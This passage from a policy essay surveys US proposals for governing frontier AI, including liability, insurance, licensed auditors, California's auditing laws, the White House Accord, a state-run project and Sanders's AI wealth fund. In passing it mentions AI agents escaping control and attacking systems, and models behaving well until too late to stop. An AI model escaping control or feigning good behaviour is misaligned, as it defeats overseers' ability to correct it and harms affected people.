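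The charge that safety laws entrench large companies has become more plausible since 2024, because the companies have gone from opposing such laws to supporting them. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about its effect on liability and open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. The law also requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which the largest companies will influence most. But the main costs fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, and start-ups below that line don't need an audit or a published safety plan. A better explanation for the companies' support is that, apart from the audits, the law requires little they don't already do, and they prefer one standard across several states to many different ones.

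That explanation should worry anyone who hopes to strengthen the laws, because companies that accept a disclosure rule may still fight a rule that can stop a release. If they do, campaigners can quote Anthropic's 2024 letter, in which the company wrote that detailed requirements, like those for aircraft and cars, might make sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years". The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, more than three years after that letter.

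## Liability, insurance and private auditors

Illinois will soon make frontier developers hire private auditors, and some members of the movement would rely on private parties far more. They doubt that officials can work out which precautions a company should take. They would rather use courts, insurers or licensed auditors to make carelessness expensive, and let the company find the cheapest way to avoid the expense. Politicians have taken the most interest in auditors. In September 2026 California enacted two laws about them, and six AI companies promised President Trump that they would work with some.

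### Damages for near-misses

Tort law lets people sue those who have harmed them. Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, wants to use it to prevent an AI catastrophe. His research is mostly about climate change, according to *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024). He treats the danger from AI much as an economist treats pollution, as a cost that companies impose on everyone else and ought to pay themselves.

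*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his LessWrong summary of the idea, identifies two faults in current American law. Victims have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim.

Weil would replace negligence with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes however careful it was. American law already applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that frontier AI belongs in the same class. Because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, a developer could take every precaution its industry considers reasonable, cause a disaster anyway, and owe nothing under negligence.

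Strict liability alone does little to prevent the worst outcomes. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* points out that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. He would therefore make developers pay before such a disaster happens. When a smaller accident shows that a developer was also risking a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

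Some invented numbers show how this would work. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $1 billion, but the developer can ignore nearly all of it, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid. Suppose the same flaw has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident whose victims can sue. The court can then set the punitive damages with a simple formula:

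damages per accident = (chance of disaster × cost of disaster) ÷ chance of accident

That gives $1 billion ÷ 1/100, or $100 billion. The developer has a 1-in-100 chance of paying that amount, so its expected bill is $1 billion, the same as the loss it was imposing on everyone else. A safeguard that costs $200 million and halves both risks now saves the developer $500 million in expected damages, so it is worth buying.

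The incentive goes wrong if a safeguard prevents the accident but not the disaster. A developer that spent $200 million on eliminating the accident alone would save the whole $1 billion while leaving the disaster as likely as before. In a reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil conceded that companies might get rid of such "warning shots" without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He answers that the formula should give heavy weight to elasticity, meaning how far the chance of disaster falls when the chance of the accident falls. A developer would then pay little or no extra penalty if its chatbot libeled a politician, because preventing libel does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. It would pay a large extra penalty if its AI agent escaped its control and damaged a hospital's computers.

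The greater difficulty is that few companies could pay. A developer worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion, so in the example its expected bill is only $200 million, a fifth of the risk it creates. The richest technology companies might survive a $100 billion award, but the example also assumes a disaster that costs fairly little. If a court valued each life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the death of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, and the same formula would give damages of $800 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output.

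Another obstacle is the Supreme Court's 2003 ruling that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $1 billion of damage, that rule would limit the punitive award to about $9 billion, less than a tenth of what the formula requires. Weil's proposal therefore needs judges to make an exception for AI as well as legislators to pass a law.

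### Insurance that prices the risk

Weil offers compulsory insurance as a partial answer to the problem of bankrupt defendants. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a talk in which he proposed that the required cover should grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

A developer would have to buy an insurance policy before training or releasing a powerful model. The insurer would examine the model and the company's safeguards, estimate the likelihood of a claim, and set a premium. In the invented example, a $100 billion policy against a 1-in-100 accident would cost at least $1 billion, plus the insurer's margin. Even the developer worth $20 billion would then pay the full expected cost of its risk in advance. If it could convince the insurer that a new safeguard had halved the risk, its premium would fall by about $500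 million. If no insurer would cover the model at a price the developer could afford, the developer could not build it. Insurers could therefore block a model, as MIRI's staff would like a government to be able to do, but they would do so only to protect their own money.

Insurers usually work out premiums from records of past losses, such as car crashes. There have been no AI catastrophes, so they would have to rely on the judgement of the same researchers who disagree about whether the danger is real. Insurers also stay solvent by covering many people who are unlikely to all claim at once. A fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of businesses on the same day, and spreading the cover among several insurers would help only up to the limit of their combined funds.

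Like developers, insurers have reason to ignore extinction, since nobody would be left to claim. Their premiums would include nothing for it unless courts first began awarding Weil's punitive damages for smaller accidents. Some states, including California and New York, generally bar insurers from covering punitive damages, so legislators there would have to change that rule too. Compulsory insurance is therefore a much better tool against a $5 billion cyberattack than against the loss of human control of AI.

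### Private regulators with licences

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market in regulation. The government would decide what result it wants and license several private regulators, which could be businesses or non-profits, to achieve it. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators to supervise it directly, and the government would supervise the regulators.

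Their later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), gives examples from other industries. A government that wanted banks to lend more widely could set a minimum level of access to credit and leave private regulators to work out how banks should reach it. In AI, a private regulator might use risk assessments, benchmarks, special hardware, or red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. A private regulator could lose its licence if its clients missed the government's target.

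Clark and Hadfield expect competition among licensed regulators to produce better and cheaper methods of regulation, but not laxer ones, because every regulator has to meet the same target. Under ordinary performance-based regulation, by contrast, each company chooses its own way to meet the government's target, so nobody outside the company needs to understand the method.

The design works only if the government can tell whether the target has been met. That is fairly easy with bank loans or road deaths but very hard with extinction, because a year without a catastrophe could be due to good regulation or to luck. The government would need to measure something else, such as how often testers can get a model to help them make a virus, and it would need experts to choose the tests and recognise when a company was gaming them. The design reduces the number of experts the state needs, but *Regulatory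 Markets* accepts that governments must still build up enough technical expertise to judge the results.

### California's auditing laws

In 2025 Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private auditing, proposed a California bill, SB 813, which the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney introduced. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have provided an "affirmative defence" against claims that a certified product had injured someone or damaged property. Such a defence defeats a claim even if everything the victim says is true. The only exception would have been for intentional misconduct.

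The committee's staff called this "near total immunity" and gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety faults, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the bill would have prevented the family from suing either the company or the software's developer, though the certifier might have lost its designation. The staff also noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry.

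Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, opposed the bill. The Chamber thought terms such as "heightened care" were too vague and objected to keeping the industry out of the certifying bodies. The Consumer Attorneys objected to the immunity and also argued that it was unnecessary, because a company can already tell a court that it followed a respected safety standard, and the court can decide how much weight to give that.

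McNerney soon dropped the immunity. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version in which a certificate created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which victims could rebut with evidence. The bill stalled in that committee on 23 May 2025, according to Plural's *SB 813* (2025). McNerney revived it the next year with an even weaker reward for certification.

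| Version of SB 813 | What an audit or certificate was worth in court | What a victim needed in order to win |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence | Proof of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Evidence that it did not |
| As signed, September 2026 | A fact that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | An ordinary case |

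The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, adds little to what the Consumer Attorneys said companies already had. It may even discourage some companies from commissioning an audit, because a report that lists a model's faults could help a victim's lawyer, and a company that never commissions an audit has no such report to hand over.

SB 813 no longer rewards developers for undergoing an audit, and it states explicitly that they don't have to undergo one to do business in California. It directs the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 2028 which auditors are expert and independent enough to call themselves "independent verification organizations". Developers may pay these organisations at market rates, but may not make payment depend on the result. The agency can withdraw the title for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity, among other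 reasons.

A companion law, AB 1405 by the Democratic assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers all auditors who check whether an AI company's internal controls comply with state law. From 2029 they must register with the same agency. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors may not review their own earlier work or send anyone to audit a matter that person was responsible for at the company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for ten years, and the agency can remove those who break the rules from the register. Bauer-Kahan said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

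Several safety groups supported SB 813 during its final summer, some conditionally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI among the supporters. It lists Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project as groups that would support the bill if legislators changed it. The bill would then have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about hospitals, banks, power grids and every other place where companies use AI. Legislators later dropped the commission, and the Senate approved the final text by 37 votes to 0.

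Newsom signed both bills on 9 September 2026. OpenAI supported them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, complained that California was writing its own rules before national and international standards were ready.

California licenses private auditors, as in Clark and Hadfield's design, but it does not require companies to hire them, and the government sets no target. Newsom himself seems to have found the laws too slow or too weak. Nine days after signing them, he ordered the agency to publish its criteria by May 2027 and to open the register that year. He also asked it to advise him by 16 November on stronger measures, including auditors stationed inside frontier companies and a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers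 to be able to shut their models down.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It commits each company to four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The company monitors its own models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

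Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The accord does not name the auditors or say what they must test, so each company can choose its own auditor and set the scope of the audit. None of the four layers includes publishing the auditor's findings. A board that receives a damaging report answers to shareholders, who would lose money if the board delayed a release.

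The accord may still have some effect. Its signatories have said publicly that a responsible frontier company has outside auditors, and a victim's lawyer could cite that in a negligence case to argue that a company without them was careless. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also quotes a statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

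In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already published a draft of such a law for discussion, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal centre would license independent verification organisations, and the largest frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The organisation would see unredacted records and judge whether the company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it. The centre could refer violations to the attorney general. The bill would be much closer to a regulatory market than anything California or the White House has adopted, though the centre would not set the safety target that Clark and Hadfield wanted.

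### The case for relying on private parties

Supporters argue that developers know far more about their models than officials do, and that a rule requiring a particular test or safeguard may be out of date before it takes effect. For this reason, the Alliance for Secure AI praised SB 813 for keeping technical requirements out of the statute. The threat of damages does not become outdated in the same way, because it gives developers a reason to use whichever safeguard works best at the time, including one that legislators don't know about.

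Liability also needs no new agency, because courts already exist and lawyers will take a strong case for a share of the winnings. They can act while Congress is deadlocked, and the industry cannot stop them by lobbying a single regulator.

Members of the movement disagree about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government regulates frontier AI properly. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that companies do not bear the risks they create.

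Anthropic has moved away from Weil's position. In 2024 it wanted companies to choose their own precautions and to face liability if these proved defective. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was comparing frontier models to aircraft. He wanted qualified third parties to test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted the government to make the final decision, with the power to block or reverse a release.

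### Extinction, lenient auditors and proof

Weil accepts that a court cannot compensate anyone for extinction, and he proposes punitive damages to answer that objection. But they work only if smaller accidents come first. In the invented example, the accident was a hundred times more likely than the disaster. If the accident were only ten times more likely, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the damages would have to rise to $1 trillion to give the same incentive, and even fewer companies could pay. If no smaller accident came first, no award would be large enough. The case for liability is therefore weakest on the assumptions of Eliezer Yudkowsky's circle, who fear a model clever enough to behave well until it is too late to stop it. Someone who expects AI to fail often and visibly before it becomes dangerous has more reason to trust the courts.

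The usual complaint against private auditors is that they compete to be lenient. In 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff warned of a "race to the bottom" because certifiers that depend on developers for business have a reason to lower their standards. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper that models regulatory markets mathematically, adds the possibility that AI companies will buy the start-ups that regulate them.

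California's ban on payment by results deals with only part of this. An auditor that finds serious faults still gets its fee, but the client can hire a more lenient one next year. Anthropic has suggested paying evaluators from government money or a common fund, so that they don't depend on any one developer. That would help, particularly if the state also assigned auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose. Clark and Hadfield would rely on private regulators' fear of losing their licences, which works only if the government can spot a lenient regulator before its client causes a disaster.

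The third difficulty is that even under strict liability, where victims need not prove that the developer was careless, they must still prove that its model caused the harm. Suppose a gang writes a computer virus with the help of two companies' models and a third, freely downloadable one. Each company can argue that the gang would have written the virus without its model. But courts have long divided blame among several defendants, and companies' records of what users asked their models would help. Accidents in which an AI agent acts on its own should be easier to trace, as the attack on Hugging Face was.

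Nobody has comparable experience of proving how close the world came to a catastrophe. Under Weil's formula, a jury would have to estimate that risk as a number, and doubling the estimate would double the damages. When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, a change of wording doubled their median estimate of the risk. This difficulty is an objection to the merits of Weil's proposals, whereas he says most objections come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or the politics. A developer that cannot predict within a factor of ten what it might owe will find it hard to decide how much to spend on safety, although an unpredictable threat of ruin may still make it more careful than no threat would.

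### Public support

Polls on related questions are somewhat encouraging for supporters of liability. A majority of Californians backed SB 1047 in the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, but the question combined liability with safety tests, so the result doesn't show how many people wanted liability.

The case for independent auditors has usually rested on distrust of both government and AI companies. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney argued for SB 813 by claiming that about two in three Americans doubt the federal government's ability to regulate AI well, and that nearly six in ten do not trust companies to handle it responsibly. The office did not name the pollster, but other polls have found similar distrust of both. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey about who should decide how advanced AI develops, independent scientific organisations ranked above AI companies. An auditor chosen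 and paid by the developer may not benefit much from that trust.

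## Government control and public ownership of AI companies

Oversight by courts, insurers and auditors would leave AI companies in private hands. Some people who fear a catastrophe think no private company should control superintelligence, and others want the public to own part of what the companies build. Critics call both ideas nationalisation, and journalists use the word even more loosely. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public should own half of the largest AI companies, Broadband Breakfast ran the headline *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026), while Gizmodo called the proposal "diet nationalization".

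At least four arrangements go by that name, and they give the government very different powers.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| State-run security project | The government gathers leading researchers and computers in one secret programme | Build superintelligence before rival countries and keep spies out |
| Direction of private firms | Companies stay private, but the government steers them with contracts, purchasing rules or emergency powers | Make companies serve national security |
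| Public equity stake | The government holds shares, collects dividends and may vote | Share the profits, and perhaps influence decisions |
| Public developer | A publicly funded body builds its own models alongside the companies | Give people an alternative to corporate AI |

Swiss public universities became public AI developers in 2025, when they released a language model called Apertus. A public developer does not restrain its private competitors, and a 5 per cent stake in a company would not let the government stop a dangerous training run. Emergency powers might let the government stop one without owning any shares.

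### Aschenbrenner's Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the coming decade of AI. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running a programme, which he called "The Project", to build superintelligence. He thought officials would step in once they understood the stakes, and he recommended that they prepare.

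Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture in which AI labs and cloud providers would work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The core researchers, a few hundred people, would move to a secure site. He did not expect the government to seize the companies' shares.

Aschenbrenner argued that once AI can do AI research, developers could squeeze years of progress into months, and the country that got there first would gain a decisive military advantage. A rival could also get there by stealing a model's weights, which would give it the benefit of all the money spent on training. He thought the labs' security was far too weak to stop Chinese intelligence, and that only a government could vet staff and guard buildings well enough. A secure lead would give the project time to slow down at the most dangerous moment and work on alignment. The surgical pause depends on the same reasoning,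 but in Aschenbrenner's plan the government would decide when to use the lead.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. It proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest military priority for the supplies they needed. This was closer to steering private firms than to the original Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran. It was less cautious than Aschenbrenner's plan, because the commission made speed the goal and did not explain how anyone would control the result. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute attacked the recommendation for that reason, arguing that if nobody can control such a system, the country that wins the race can't control it either.

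### Security, racing and abuse of power

The best argument for a single project is that it could reduce the risk of theft. Suppose five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of losing their best model to spies in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. A single project would therefore be safer even if spies had a 30 per cent chance of breaching it. But spies who now divide their efforts between five companies would concentrate on one target, and a single breach would give them everything the country had. The government could also order all five companies to improve their security without merging them. If that cut each company's risk to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 10 per cent.

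The effect on racing is harder to judge because there are two races, one between American companies and one between countries. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined both in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging the companies would end the race between them, so none would need to skip safety tests to beat the others. It might also lengthen the American lead by pooling computing power. But China could see an official American project as a threat and start a crash programme, which would cancel some of that gain.

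In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that China would try to stop the United States from building an AI weapon that could dominate it. China could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, attack the power supply of its data centres or, in the extreme, bomb them. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. The three called this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it could deter each country from trying to dominate the other.

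Deterrence of this kind works only if each country can tell when the other is getting close. Satellites can photograph data centres, but they can't detect a better training method, and a government that misjudges its rival's progress may attack too early or too late. Each country also has to believe that the other would risk war. American officials might doubt that China would attack a data centre in Texas, because the United States has nuclear weapons.

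Even if the threat of sabotage is credible, it is a stronger argument against racing than against government control. China would have as much reason to sabotage OpenAI as to sabotage a federal project if either were about to build superintelligence. A government project might even be easier to negotiate over, because a president could promise Beijing to slow it down and let inspectors in. Today he would first have to force several companies to comply.

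Both sides of the debate fear that somebody will use superintelligence to seize power, but they fear different people. Aschenbrenner worried about a chief executive with a private superweapon, and had more trust in elected officials, courts and a military chain of command. In a survey of 350 foreign-policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, almost 70 per cent thought frontier labs would be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035, and 75 per cent expected non-state actors to gain leverage over the state.

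Davidson and Hadshar tentatively opposed a single project, mainly because they were more worried about whoever would control it. They argued that rival companies limit one another's power, because none keeps an ability the others lack for long, and that a merger would remove this check. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden added that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them. A leader whose machines could do that work would no longer need their cooperation.

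Which danger is greater depends largely on how fast AI improves. If one company could pull far ahead within months, its rivals could not restrain it, and Aschenbrenner's preference for public control would look better. If progress is slower, competition among several companies is a safeguard, and merging them would remove it. MIRI's staff reject both options because they expect a superintelligence to escape the control of whoever builds it.

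### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can put heavy pressure on an AI company without owning any of it, as the Defense Department did with Anthropic in February 2026. The department was using Anthropic's model, Claude, under contract and wanted to be able to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

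Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president make companies put national defence orders first. He also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would discourage other military contractors from using its products. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, Hegseth announced that he would apply the label, and Anthropic sued.

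The two threats contradicted each other, since forcing a company to supply its product implies that the government needs the product, while blacklisting the company implies that the government thinks the product is unsafe. For people who want the state to control AI for the sake of safety, it matters more that Hegseth was trying to remove limits a developer had set. President Biden had used the same law for the opposite purpose in 2023, when he ordered developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

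By June Anthropic and the government were in a public dispute over the safety of a new model, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Verasight asked 1,690 adults who should have final authority when the government and an AI company disagree about safety. Forty-nine per cent chose the government and 15 per cent the companies, with hardly any difference between Democrats and Republicans. When the question named Anthropic, 30 per cent trusted the government more to judge whether a model was safe, 14 per cent trusted the company more, and more than half chose neither. Eighty-one per cent thought the government should be able to block the release of a system found to pose a risk. People who gave these answers presumably had in mind a government more cautious than the company.

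### How the Sanders fund would work

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, three months before his bill to ban superintelligence. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) would hold the shares for the public.

The U.S. Senate text requires each company to create new shares until the Treasury holds half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, so a 10 per cent stake would shrink to 5 per cent. The company must do this for every class of share, including the shares with extra votes that many founders use to keep control. A founder with 60 per cent of the votes would have 30 per cent afterwards.

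The tax is less of a one-time payment than its sponsor suggests. Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free, to keep the public's stake at half. Suppose a company worth $200 billion, half of it held by the fund, raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is then worth $210 billion, and the fund's half is worth $105 billion. The fund has gained $5 billion without paying anything, and the older private owners have lost $5 billion. AI companies depend on raising huge sums, so this rule could slow them down more than any vote by the fund, unless they borrowed instead.

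The bill defines an AI company broadly, as any business that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips and equipment for AI, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), so it would contribute shares worth about $480 billion. That is only 7 per cent of the $7 trillion that Sanders expects the fund to hold, so most of it would probably come from chip makers and the AI divisions of the technology giants. Those giants would have 90 days to split their AI divisions from the rest of their business. A start-up that sold little would not have to contribute shares, even if it trained a dangerous model.

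Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four could belong to the same party. They could not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or join one for five years after leaving. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, although courts might not enforce that protection against a president who ignores it.

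According to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, one commissioner would represent "AI safety expertise". The bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so a former executive of a frontier AI company who had never worked on safety could take that seat.

### Whether the fund could slow AI down

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes the senator as saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". The bill gives the fund power over a single company, because half the votes are enough to block any proposal that needs a majority. The fund would often have more than half of the votes cast, because many small investors don't vote. If only four-fifths of the privately held shares were voted, the fund would have 56 per cent of the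 votes cast.

The fund would also appoint as many directors as its shares allow. Company directors normally have to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. The bill would instead let the fund's directors pursue five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Shareholders could not sue them for doing so, even if it cost the company money. A director who voted to delay a model they thought was dangerous would therefore have more protection than a director has under the White House Accord.

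Slowing down the whole industry would be much harder, because of a clause meant to protect competition. The commission may not use its votes in rival companies in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" how they compete. If it made only OpenAI delay a model, Anthropic and Google could overtake OpenAI, but if it made all three delay, their lawyers could argue that it had broken the law. Company heads say competition stops them from pausing. Because the fund would own half of every competitor, it would be ideally placed to coordinate a pause, but the bill seems to forbid this. Sanders could fix the problem by exempting decisions about catastrophic risk from the clause.

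The fund's payments would also give voters a reason to oppose a slowdown. Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's value on cash payments and public services. With $7 trillion in the fund, that would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans if none went on services. A safety decision that cut the value of the shares by a tenth would cost each person about $100 a year. Taxpayers would pay nothing for the shares, and Sanders told AP that the public could not lose money even if the AI bubble burst, but people who had come to rely on the payments would lose income. Payments from Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

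It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Companies pay dividends to all their shareholders, so the fund could collect $350 billion only if the companies paid out $700 billion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic are making losses, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares. A commission under pressure to send out cheques would have to push the companies to make profits, and the obvious way to do that is to sell more powerful models.

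The bill is therefore mainly about distribution. According to its opening findings, a few oligarchs have taken the work of writers, artists and scientists without payment. One of the seven commissioners would represent public safety or national security, but public safety is only one of the fund's five goals, and the bill does not rank those goals. The pause in Sanders's September bill would do more for someone who fears extinction.

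### Reactions on the right, on the left and in the industry

Many of the bill's critics accept part of its premise. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked it but admitted that the idea appealed to people, including conservatives, according to Fortune (2026). He blamed its appeal on company heads such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had predicted huge job losses without explaining what people would gain. "I could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax," he wrote. But he warned that the bill would speed up the merging of companies and government, and that conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency should fear a central government AI even more.

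That is close to Forethought's worry about concentrated power, though he dismisses most of the movement's other fears. The worry applies better to a single state-run project than to Sanders's fund, which would leave several companies competing and would have to publish its votes every quarter. But one seven-member body would still have directors at all of those companies.

Trump liked the idea of a public stake, which he said "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". TAG24, citing Semafor, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

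OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026, two months before Sanders's bill, and Altman had pitched a public stake to Trump. Fortune (2026) reported that companies would donate the shares and that industry sources expected a stake of 1 to 5 per cent. Altman also discussed the idea with Sanders, but people in the room told AP the two remained far apart on the size of the stake. Sanders said people like Altman and Trump might be hoping to "buy off the public" with 5 per cent. Anthropic has also suggested national funds with stakes in AI.

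Altman's version would do almost nothing for safety. A 5 per cent shareholder can block very little, and the government would have a financial interest in the company's growth without controlling the company. Officials who held OpenAI shares on behalf of millions of children would find it harder to stop the release of an OpenAI model.

Free-market groups objected to the whole plan. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* calls it potentially the most destructive technology bill ever proposed and says it would give China the lead in AI. Other critics told The Center Square, a news service, that companies would move abroad. The bill would still tax companies that move their headquarters overseas but keep their managers in the United States, though it could not stop researchers from leaving to found a new company in London or Abu Dhabi. TAG24 notes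 that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites with approval, may not own more than 10 per cent of any listed company.

Some of Sanders's natural allies also disagreed with him. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), published on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, agrees with Sanders that the concentration of wealth and power is the most urgent risk from AI, but reaches a "vastly different conclusion" about the remedy. Schneier has long argued for a public developer, which would give citizens a model answerable to them without making the government a partner in the companies' profits.

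TAG24 judged that the bill had virtually no chance in Congress in 2026. Like Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, it will lapse in January unless he reintroduces it.

### Polls on public ownership

Americans dislike government ownership of companies in general but support a public stake in AI companies. In a July 2026 CNBC poll of 1,000 registered voters, 19 per cent said it was appropriate for the federal government to own part of American companies, as Wilkins reports in *Los votantes desconfían de la propiedad del gobierno en empresas*. A month earlier, 69 per cent of the adults who saw Verasight's neutral question had supported a law that would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund.

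| Poll | What people were asked about | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | Whether a significant federal stake in a private company is appropriate | 23% | 56% |
| Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | The government's purchase of a stake in the chip maker Intel | 43% | 38% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | AI companies transferring 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public | 69% | – |
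| Verasight, June 2026 | The same, with Sanders named | 64% | – |
| CNBC, July 2026 | Whether it is appropriate for the federal government to own part of US-based companies | 19% | 49% |

The wording explains much of the difference. CNBC's question named the federal government as the owner and mentioned no benefit, while Verasight's named "the American public", which makes ownership sound like a benefit to the respondent. Verasight's description also left out the costs to the companies and the commission's power over their decisions, so the 69 per cent is evidence that people like the idea of a share, but not that they want officials involved in running the companies.

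People also seem to support a specific deal more than government ownership in general. Napolitan News Service (2025) found nearly twice as much support for the Intel stake as for government stakes in general, in the same survey. Voters still wanted the government to sell its Intel shares as quickly as possible, by 43 per cent to 32. The stake has since grown in value from $8.9 billion to $42 billion, according to Wilkins, which may have made such stakes more attractive.

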